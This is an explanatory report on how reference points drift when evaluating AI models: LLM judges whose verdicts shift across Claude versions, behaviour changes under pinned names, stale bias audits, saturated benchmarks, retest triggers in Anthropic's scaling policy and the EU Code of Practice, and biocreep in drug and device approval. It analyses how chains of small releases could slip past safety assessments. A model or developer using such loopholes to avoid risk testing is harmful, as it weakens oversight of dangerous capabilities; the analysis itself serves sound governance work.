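*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) followed a longer line of much stronger models. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, and Guo had each one review the same 24 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, using the official form. The form has four ratings, and the top two favor acceptance. Opus 4.6 gave one of those two ratings to 82% of the papers. The share fell to 46% with Opus 4.7, rose to 54% with Opus 4.8, then fell to 17% with Opus 5 and 12% with Opus 5.5. The next table compares two versions only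 on papers that both reviewed, after Guo excluded a few reviews that included a claim to recognize the paper.

| Comparison | Change in share favored | Papers moving down | Papers moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | −36 points | 8 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | +8 points | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | −38 points | 9 | 0 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | −4 points | 2 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | −68 points | 15 | 0 |

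Two large drops account for nearly all of the change, and a stepwise check with a ten-point margin would have caught both. Random variation can't explain them, because rerunning the first and last versions changed the verdict on only one paper each. The overall change also appeared in 183 papers drawn at random, where the share fell from 62% to 10%, with 95 papers moving down and none up.

Guo compared eleven pairs of consecutive model generations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The share fell by 25 to 71 points in six comparisons and moved by 12 points or less in the other five. This is good evidence that verdicts change in jumps between named releases. We can't infer much from it about the kind of decline in the twenty-update example, because comparing named releases can't reveal many small updates spread over the months between them.

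The original version, Opus 4.6, was also a poor standard. Human reviewers favored acceptance in 31% of their reviews of these papers, so Opus 4.6 was far more generous than human reviewers, while Opus 5.5 was stricter. The acceptance share fell from 82% with Opus 4.6 to 54% with Opus 4.8, which would count as a large deviation from the original but was closer to the human share. For this task, the human share is a better target than that of any earlier version.

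### When the judge changes

Many tests have no answer key, so developers use another language model as a judge to grade the answers. If the judge changes too, the difference in scores between the original model and the latest one mixes the change in the model with the change in the judge. This happens, for example, when a developer graded the original model with last year's judge and grades the latest model with this year's. Guo's results show how large the effect of changing the judge can be. A conference that flagged every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 with Opus 4.6 as its judge, and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5.

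In October 2026, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, proposed a way to work out what has changed in a judge and what to do about it. They describe the score that judge v gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) lists the item's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and w_v contains the weight the judge gives to each. b_v sets how generous or strict the judge is overall, and g_v turns the total into a score. An update can change w_v, b_v or g_v.

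| Class of change | What changes | Effect | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | b_v | All scores shift, but the ranking stays the same | Calibrate, by converting old scores to the new scale |
| Order | w_v | Items change places in the ranking | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | g_v becomes nearly flat | Most items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

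Calibration can't correct for a change in how the judge ranks items. If the old judge gave two items the same score and the new judge gives them different scores, no formula applied to the old scores can reproduce the difference. Calibration also can't restore lost resolution, because the scores no longer contain the missing distinctions.

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open models on research proposals that human reviewers had already rated for quality. Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, which they classify as mainly a change of origin. Gemma 4 scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on average, but it scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher, a change of order that the average almost completely hid.

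Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote different, specific comments on each, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. On code reviews, the same model could tell good work from bad. A judge therefore needs testing on the kind of material it will grade.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that takes about 200 calls to the new judge, on items of known quality. It first checks whether more than half the scores are identical, or whether the judge can barely separate sound items from flawed ones. It then checks whether the ranking has changed more than it does when the same judge grades the items twice, and finally whether more than 10% of items have crossed the pass mark. They set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, but fixed them before testing two further pairs. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended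 calibration. On a larger set, the two judges disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions, and calibration reduced this to 19%.

That remaining 19% is a serious weakness, and the Qwen results may explain why it persists. Even in those results, the ranking changed more than between two runs of the same judge, and the best straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in the changes to individual scores. Real updates seem to mix the classes. Calibration may be good enough for comparing averages, but rescoring is safer for decisions about single items. A developer who has kept the original model's answers can have the new judge grade them, even if the original model no longer runs.

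As another fix, Guo had each judge accept the top 30% of papers in its own ranking, which is a form of re-anchoring. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. But the change did not clearly affect how well either version agreed with human reviewers.

### The same name, opposite results

To protect customers from unannounced changes, some providers offer *pinned* model names, which usually include a date and should always refer to the same version. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports opposite results from the same pinned name a month apart.

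In Liu's experiment, an agent chooses among eleven ways of prompting a model, such as "solve step by step". A judge compares the answers, and the agent shifts its choices toward those that win. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task affected what the agent later preferred on another. A value of zero means no effect, and Liu counts anything above about 0.5 as substantial. In May 2026, with the judge pinned to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, the same experiment gave zero in all eight runs.

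Liu calls a silent update to the model the only plausible explanation, but the evidence for this is weak. Both sets of runs reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, which could have been at fault. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same model name through a different service, and the effect was back at 1.25. The paper describes a test through this second service as a completed replication on the official interface, but also states, in its list of limitations, that nobody attempted one.

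The zeros also look suspicious. Every verdict changes the agent's preferences, whether the chosen prompt wins or loses, so eight runs with no measurable difference suggest that no usable verdicts reached the agent. Liu excluded another GPT-4o run from the paper as a data error because its accuracy was zero. A broken connection explains the June results at least as well as a changed model, and it also explains why the effect returned.

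*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives stronger evidence that behavior can change under a pinned name. Between June and August, one part of the bias it measured fell by half while a related part stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions it had answered before. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. Under settings meant to recover its June behavior, it reasoned first in every run. The paper attributes the change to the provider's software for running the model, which customers can't pin, rather than to the model's weights.

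### When an audit goes out of date

An audit describes a model on the day of the test, but people may rely on the results for much longer. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit of a commercial model stays accurate for that long.

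Facchini asked models whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each run used 5,400 calls. One model, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same pinned name in September 2026, so Facchini could repeat its September 2025 audit with identical prompts. A further run five weeks later showed how much the results varied over a short period.

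In the first audit, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money. A year later the gap was 0.37, and five weeks after that it was 0.38. Founders with French names initially had an advantage of 0.30 over those with White American names, which fell to zero after a year and was 0.07 in the final run. The nine effects in the audit had changed significantly when tested together, but no single effect had under the strictest test. The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence for a change in any one effect. The 2025 run didn't record which model the provider reported using, so the only evidence of which model it used is the code that requested it.

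The five-week repeat is valuable because it shows how much the results vary over a short period. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities fell from 0.34 to 0.17 between September and October 2026, and it had also varied between 0.27 and 0.42 within a single run. For a model that varies this much, two audits a year apart couldn't distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation.

The other three models from the 2025 audit were no longer available in the same way, because Google and Mistral had retired theirs and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Their successors also favored founders from elite universities. With DeepSeek's, the gap between how often the model funded these founders and how often it funded others grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,400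 to €9,400. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

The direction of the bias therefore lasted longer than its size or form. Facchini concludes that an audit can stop describing the model in use if the provider replaces or retires the model, or keeps it but changes how it runs, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. Customers may get little warning of either kind of change. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice where their policies promised six.

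For this reason, Facchini recommends auditing a model again whenever it changes and recording in every response which version produced it. Fan and colleagues also tie new audits to changes in the model, such as new weights or a new training recipe, and reject any fixed number of months between audits. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks use software to check regularly with the provider whether the version has changed, because an unannounced update can make a bank's own validation out of date. Rules on retesting models for severe risks also have to specify what triggers a retest.

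A trigger based on announced changes would have missed whatever happened to GPT-4.1, because the name stayed the same and every response in 2026 still reported the version Facchini had requested. Customers who rely on an audit therefore also need to rerun a small part of it regularly, even when the provider reports no change. If the results change by more than they do between two runs close together, a full audit is needed.

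### Tests that run out of room

A test can also stop measuring progress because models get too good at it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard maths problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Once a model scores 97.6%, the next one can gain at most 2.4 points, so a developer who kept using the test would see scores level off even if the models kept improving.

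Many tests lose most of their power well before that. Xu and Wu ran samples from eleven public tests on their three GPT models and looked for questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 7% to 27% of the questions qualified on three widely used tests, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. Each model was almost always right or almost always wrong on the rest, so those questions could detect only a very large change. A test with 1,000 questions may therefore have fewer than 300 that are sensitive to a typical update.

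A saturated test can still detect losses. If a model scored 80% on Tier 4 when its predecessor had scored 97.6%, its developer would have a clear reason to hold the release. It makes sense to keep old tests for regression checks and to measure growth with harder ones.

Linking the old test to the new one takes planning, because someone has to run the same models on both while both still give those models different scores. For example, two models that tie at 97% on the old test might score 20% and 60% on the new one. Older models that scored in the middle of the old test could provide the link, but only if they still run and don't all score zero on the new test.

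## When a new model must be tested again for severe risks

A developer can run an ordinary regression check on every release. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes much longer, because testers need subject experts, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and time to try what a determined attacker would try. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allows about a month for a full assessment. Developers who release models more often than that can't repeat the assessment each time, so their policies say how much a model may change before another one is due. The reference point from which that change is measured determines whether a developer can avoid further testing by releasing many small updates.

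### Four times the effective compute

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic set absolute limits, which it called capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons, such as biological weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and strengthen its safeguards.

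To decide whether a model needed the full assessment, Anthropic first checked whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through one. Either of two changes since that model was enough:

- Performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated.

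The executive in charge of the policy could also order an assessment. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

*Effective compute* is a single measure of the gains from larger training runs and better algorithms. A model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well as the baseline would have with K times the training computation. Switching to an algorithm that needs half the computation for the same result doubles effective compute, and doubling the computation as well makes the total increase fourfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but said that how to measure it was an open research question. It had no similar measure for improvements after pretraining, so it counted those in months.

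Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, and the developer has just assessed a model in full.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the last assessed model | Full assessment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.4 | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |

A developer who compared each release with the previous one would never reach the fourfold threshold. By the eighth release, the model would have about 26 times the effective compute of the last model tested, and no assessment would be due. The calendar rule would fail in the same way, because a company that released a model every month would never accumulate six months of fine-tuning between releases.

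Comparing each new model with the last assessed model closes this loophole. The reference moves forward at each full assessment, but this re-anchoring is fairly safe because each new reference has passed a test against absolute limits. In the twenty-update example, each version only had to be nearly as good as its predecessor.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. Two early frameworks had comparable rules with different numbers. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grew by half with each release, a twofold rule measured from the last tested model would require tests at the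 second release, and a sixfold rule at the fifth.

### Three months or six

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, allowed up to three months of fine-tuning between assessments. The October 2024 revision extended this to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

Critics said that the revision had weakened the policy. One accepted six months for now but thought it would be too long once models were closer to dangerous and progress was faster. The critic argued that developers should by then test the final version of each model before release, although this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests. The critic also objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, which set no firm deadline.

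An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. Another participant thought the change was meant to specify when testing had to start. The old rule seemed to require testers to finish each round within three months of the end of the previous one. That is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take, and Anthropic had recently missed the deadline by three days. The critic accepted that Anthropic meant no more than six months but still wanted a commitment that outsiders could check. That seems fair, since under the 2025 text testing should only "ideally" end within about a month of the trigger.

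The revision also dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level, because Anthropic didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic estimates that improvements after pretraining yield a gain of about threefold a year, or 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. Just before a new assessment fell due, a model could have nearly four times the effective compute of the last assessed model, multiplied by those later gains. With a three-month limit, the total is at most 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3, which a sixfold buffer covers, but with a six-month limit it rises to about 6.9, which the buffer would not have covered.

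Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much better a model would do by the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. This could work as well as a fixed buffer, but it depends much more on the company's judgment.

The critic was right to worry about faster progress. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computation grew 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, or about 12-fold together. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months, so the six-month calendar rule would require a test first. At twice the pace, a fourfold increase takes less than three and a half months, and the compute rule would require tests twice as often. But a model that changed only through fine-tuning could still go six months without a test,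 and in that time it would improve as much as it used to in a year.

### What the 2026 policy compares

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer uses a fourfold rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a given date, however little they have changed. It also covers models used only inside the company if their risks from automated research or serious misalignment significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report.

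Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than all of those models.

If Anthropic makes three small releases without publishing an analysis of any of them, it must still compare the fourth with the last model it did analyse, as under the old policy. But moving the reference now takes less work, because an analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, also counts. Anthropic says it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard. It could therefore use a series of brief analyses to keep the reference close behind the newest model until the next full report, up to six months later. The policy also gives no number for "significantly",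 so outsiders can't calculate when an analysis is due.

Risk Reports use several reference points. For each danger, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and says whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold. It compares the safeguards stepwise, by describing noteworthy changes since the previous report. If a company relaxed a safeguard slightly before each of five reports, a reader would need all five to see the total change. However, under the policy, Anthropic should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

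Anthropic may also justify a decision partly by *marginal risk*, the risk its own model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This reference point moves with the whole industry. If every developer argued that its next model was only slightly more dangerous than its rivals' latest, the total danger could rise a long way through small increases. To guard against this, the policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

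For weapons, Anthropic has used a fixed reference to avoid the same problem. Under the 2025 policy, it compared what attackers could do using the model with what they could have done using the online resources of 2023. Comparing each model with the previous year's would have made every advance look small. Anthropic acknowledged that the fixed comparison was hard to make, and it gets harder as fewer people work without newer tools. The 2026 threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons still gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

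### Twice the pace of progress without AI

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. In 2025, Anthropic defined this threshold against a fixed period, 2018 to early 2024. A model would meet it if the effective compute of the world's best model grew as much in one year as it would have in two years at that period's average pace. Anthropic estimated the average at 35-fold a year, including improvements made after pretraining, so the threshold was 35², which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

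The 2026 policy defines the baseline by what caused the progress instead of by dates. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees or expects progress at double the rate of two baselines:

- the fastest pace it has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant contributions from AI
- the pace it would now expect without those contributions

It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling and that the trend will speed up progress further.

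The observed pace is a fixed reference taken from history. The expected pace is closer to an inaction baseline, since it is how fast progress would be now if AI had done little of the research. Anthropic considered a case where progress would have slowed sharply without AI, but research done by AI has kept it at its old pace. Progress is then much faster than the expected pace but no faster than the observed one. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out AI's contribution.

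A stepwise comparison would be a poor choice here. If progress became 40% faster every year, its pace would never double from one year to the next, but after three years it would be 2.7 times the original.

The baselines in the policy become harder to estimate over time. The period before AI contributed much to research is over, so nobody can collect more data from it. Comparing old models with new ones also requires tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for either group. The pace of research expected without AI is even harder to estimate, because computing power and staff numbers have also grown, and no comparable company is doing the same research without AI.

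METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered these problems when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

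METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

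The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, which would mean the baseline was wrong, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's staff were also using AI coding tools before October 2025, so the baseline period may already include some acceleration due to AI, which would make the speed-up look smaller than it is.

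METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now exactly twice as fast as in the earlier period, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before because of other factors, such as more computing power. The actual pace would be double the historical baseline but only about 1.7 times (2/1.2) the pace expected without AI. On these figures, Anthropic would have met one half of its test and missed the other. The figures are too uncertain to settle the matter, but they show that the result can depend on which baseline a company uses.

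Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, but the evidence is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

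In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, replied that Anthropic seemed to have met it already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

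Anthropic could do this because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. This is sensible for a warning, since a company that waited for a precise measurement might get it too late. But the decision then rests on a forecast that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold.

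### Models "similarly safe" to a reference

European rules use comparison with an earlier model to reduce a developer's duties. The EU's AI Act has special requirements for models that pose *systemic risk*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter is by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues.

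Under the Code, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. For each of its most capable models, it must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed since the last report or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

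A developer has fewer duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. For the risk in question, the developer doesn't need to have independent experts test the model or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer no longer has to make the six-monthly updates either.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

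1. It was on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There is no other good reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards that could be expected to materially increase the risk.

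This test is one-sided, like a regression check, but here a higher score counts against the new model. An old reference therefore becomes harder to meet as models improve. Few new frontier models will score as low as one from early 2025, so the lighter duties should mainly help developers of smaller or less capable models. One weakness is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having had a full assessment.

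The Code doesn't say directly whether a model accepted by comparison with a reference model can become the reference for the next one. If it can, negligible gains on a biology benchmark could add up, as the small losses did in the twenty-update example, unless the developer noticed some other sign of greater risk.

The wording suggests that this isn't allowed. A model released since July 2025 can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. If a reference loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it to be dangerous, the Code gives the developer six months to find another reference or to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for any model that relied on it. A model that still has parts missing hasn't completed the full assessment, so it shouldn't qualify as a reference.

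A developer could answer that the exemptions are part of the process, so a model that used them has still completed it. The stricter reading seems better, because under the Code developers should interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk, and a chain of exempt models would defeat that aim. Still, the drafters could easily have added a sentence ruling out such chains, and medical device regulators have long allowed similar ones.

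## Medicines and devices approved by comparison with earlier ones

In the United States, a company can sell a medical device because it resembles an older device, which may have reached the market because it resembled a still older one. New medicines usually need a clinical trial, but the trial often compares them with an earlier medicine instead of a placebo. Statisticians have long worried about the cumulative effect of such comparisons, and designers of self-changing AI agents now use the statisticians' main tool, the non-inferiority test.

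### The non-inferiority test

When a treatment already prevents deaths or serious illness, it is usually unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo, so researchers compare the new treatment with the existing one. The new treatment can be less effective by up to a set margin, because it may be safer or easier to take.

International guidelines define the margin as the largest difference that doctors could accept, and require it to be smaller than the existing treatment's own advantage over placebo, because otherwise a drug that did nothing could pass. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators derive one margin from what is clinically acceptable and another from how much of the old treatment's effect the new one must keep, usually at least half, and then apply the narrower of the two.

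The new treatment passes if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the existing treatment excludes a shortfall as large as the margin. Suppose the existing treatment cures 80% of patients, the margin is five percentage points, and each group has 500 patients. The interval then extends about five points either side of the measured difference, so the new treatment has to do at least as well as the old one in the trial. An equally good treatment passes only half the time, one that is a point worse passes about a third of the time, and one that is four points worse passes about 6% of the time.

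This is much stricter than a regression check on raw scores, because the new treatment fails unless the evidence rules out a loss larger than the margin.

A badly run non-inferiority trial can make a worse treatment look acceptable, because anything that blurs the difference between the groups helps the treatment pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. *Through the looking glass* points out that non-inferiority trials lack a check built into superiority trials, which succeed only if they detect a difference.

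### Biocreep

Suppose five successive treatments are each four points worse than the one before, and each passes a trial that allows it to be up to five points worse. The cure rate falls from 80% to 76%, 72%, 68%, 64% and then 60%. If 60% of patients would have recovered on a placebo, the fifth treatment is no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this gradual decline *biocreep*.

With 500 patients per group, the chance of all five treatments passing is less than one in a million. For each to have an 80% chance of passing, the first trial would need about 27,000 patients per group and the last about 37,000. Larger trials are usually safer, but they also make it easier to prove that a small loss is within the margin. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger, as are companies that test many candidates until one passes by chance.

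### Comparing with placebo through older trials

The fixed alternative is to ask whether the new treatment still beats placebo. A trial without a placebo group can't measure this directly, but researchers can combine it with the older trial that compared the existing treatment with placebo. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, write the calculation as

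θ_NP = θ_NS + θ_SP

N is the new treatment, S the standard one and P placebo. Each θ is the logarithm of a *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast events such as deaths occur in two groups. If patients on placebo have events 1.5 times as fast as patients on the standard drug, θ_SP is log 1.5, or 0.405. The new drug's advantage over the standard is θ_NS, which is negative if the new drug is worse. To keep at least half of the standard drug's effect, the new drug needs

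θ_NS + ½θ_SP > 0

Their example is pemetrexed, a lung cancer drug that researchers compared with an older drug, docetaxel. In an earlier trial, the hazard ratio for placebo against docetaxel was 1.78, but the confidence interval ran from 1.14 to 2.86. How well pemetrexed had to do depends on how the researchers handled that uncertainty. In the table, a result above 1 means that patients on pemetrexed did better than those on docetaxel in a trial with 400 events.

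| What pemetrexed has to show | Lowest passing result |
|---|---|
| Better than placebo, treating 1.78 as exact | 0.68 |
| Better than placebo, using the low estimate of 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Half of docetaxel's effect, combining the uncertainty of both trials | 1.01 |
| Half of docetaxel's effect, using the low estimate of 1.14 | 1.14 |

All of these calculations assume that docetaxel works as well now as it did in the old trial. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) uses the term *constancy assumption* for the assumption that the standard treatment's effect against placebo is the same in both trials. It can fail because the patients are different, other care has improved, or a disease has become resistant.

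Suppose an antibiotic once cured 80% of patients, compared with 60% on placebo, but resistance has reduced its cure rate to 65%. A new antibiotic cures 61%. It does four points worse than the old drug, which beat placebo by 20 points in its own trial, so the new drug appears to beat placebo by 16 points. If placebo still cures 60%, the real advantage is only one point. An outdated reference is harder to fix in medicine than in software, because a developer can rerun a stored copy of the original model on today's questions, but doctors often can't give today's patients a placebo.

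Requiring a new drug to keep half of the old drug's effect leaves some room for error. *Through the looking glass* reports that European regulators also suggest including a placebo group whenever that is ethical. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, trusts non-inferiority trials when the standard treatment has a large effect, several good trials have measured that effect precisely, and those trials are relevant to the new trial.

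### How often biocreep happens in simulations

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of eleven trials. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one with the highest estimated effect. The first drug's true hazard ratio was 1.5. Each new drug had to keep half of its comparator's effect. They called a drug ineffective if its true hazard ratio was 1.10 or less, and harmful if it was below 1. They simulated 1,000 series for each of nine distributions of new drugs.

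The table gives the highest rates across those nine distributions when each trial ended after 100 events. Each percentage is the share of series in which at least one bad drug won approval, not the share of approved drugs that were bad.

| Conditions | Ineffective drug approved | Harmful drug approved |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs' effects stay constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
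| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and new drugs' average effect follows the current standard's | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| As above, ignoring uncertainty about the comparator's effect | 44.0% | 35.9% |

They concluded that biocreep is rare unless the constancy assumption fails. When effects stayed constant, the standard drug's true effect tended to rise and fall over a series rather than steadily decline. Larger trials nearly eliminated the problem in most of these settings, but helped much less when fewer and fewer patients could benefit. Even with 500 events per trial, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 10.2% of those series.

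The conclusion depends partly on how the simulations generated new drugs. Every simulation with constant effects drew them from a fixed distribution, so a weak standard drug did not make the next candidate weaker. In the five-treatment example, each candidate is slightly worse than the last. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated a similar decline only when the share of patients who could benefit was also falling. In one such setting, an ineffective drug was approved in none of the series when the distribution was fixed, but in 23% when new drugs were on average slightly worse than the current standard. The paper doesn't show how often ineffective drugs would be approved if candidates declined this way but effects stayed constant.

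The choice of comparator made little difference. The researchers tried both the approved drug with the highest estimated effect and the one that gave an ineffective drug its best chance of approval. With constant effects, the highest rate of approving an ineffective drug was 6.0% with both comparators, and the highest rate for harmful drugs was 1.0% and 1.2%, respectively. A company looking for an easy comparator would want a drug whose effect earlier trials had overestimated. But such drugs tend to come late in the series, when the estimate of their effect is also less certain, and that uncertainty makes the test harder to pass.

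This is weak evidence that stepwise comparison is safe in general. Neither strategy kept the first drug as a permanent comparator, and both estimated every drug's effect by adding up the differences back to the original placebo trial. Because the differences are signed, the sum includes accumulated losses, though each trial adds uncertainty. A series of tests against only the latest comparator would not show those accumulated losses.

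The first trial also mattered a great deal. In series that ended with an ineffective drug, the first trial tended to have overestimated the first drug's effect more than usual. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo trials, not just on an earlier comparison between two drugs. This shortens the chain but still relies on the constancy assumption.

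### The ancestry of a hip implant

Many medical devices reach the US market with less evidence than this. Under a process called *510(k)*, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traces one such chain for the ASR, a hip implant that was later recalled. Its ancestry included 95 devices. Many devices used as predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and some had gone out of use because of poor clinical results. A company could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices and so combine features that no single predicate had.

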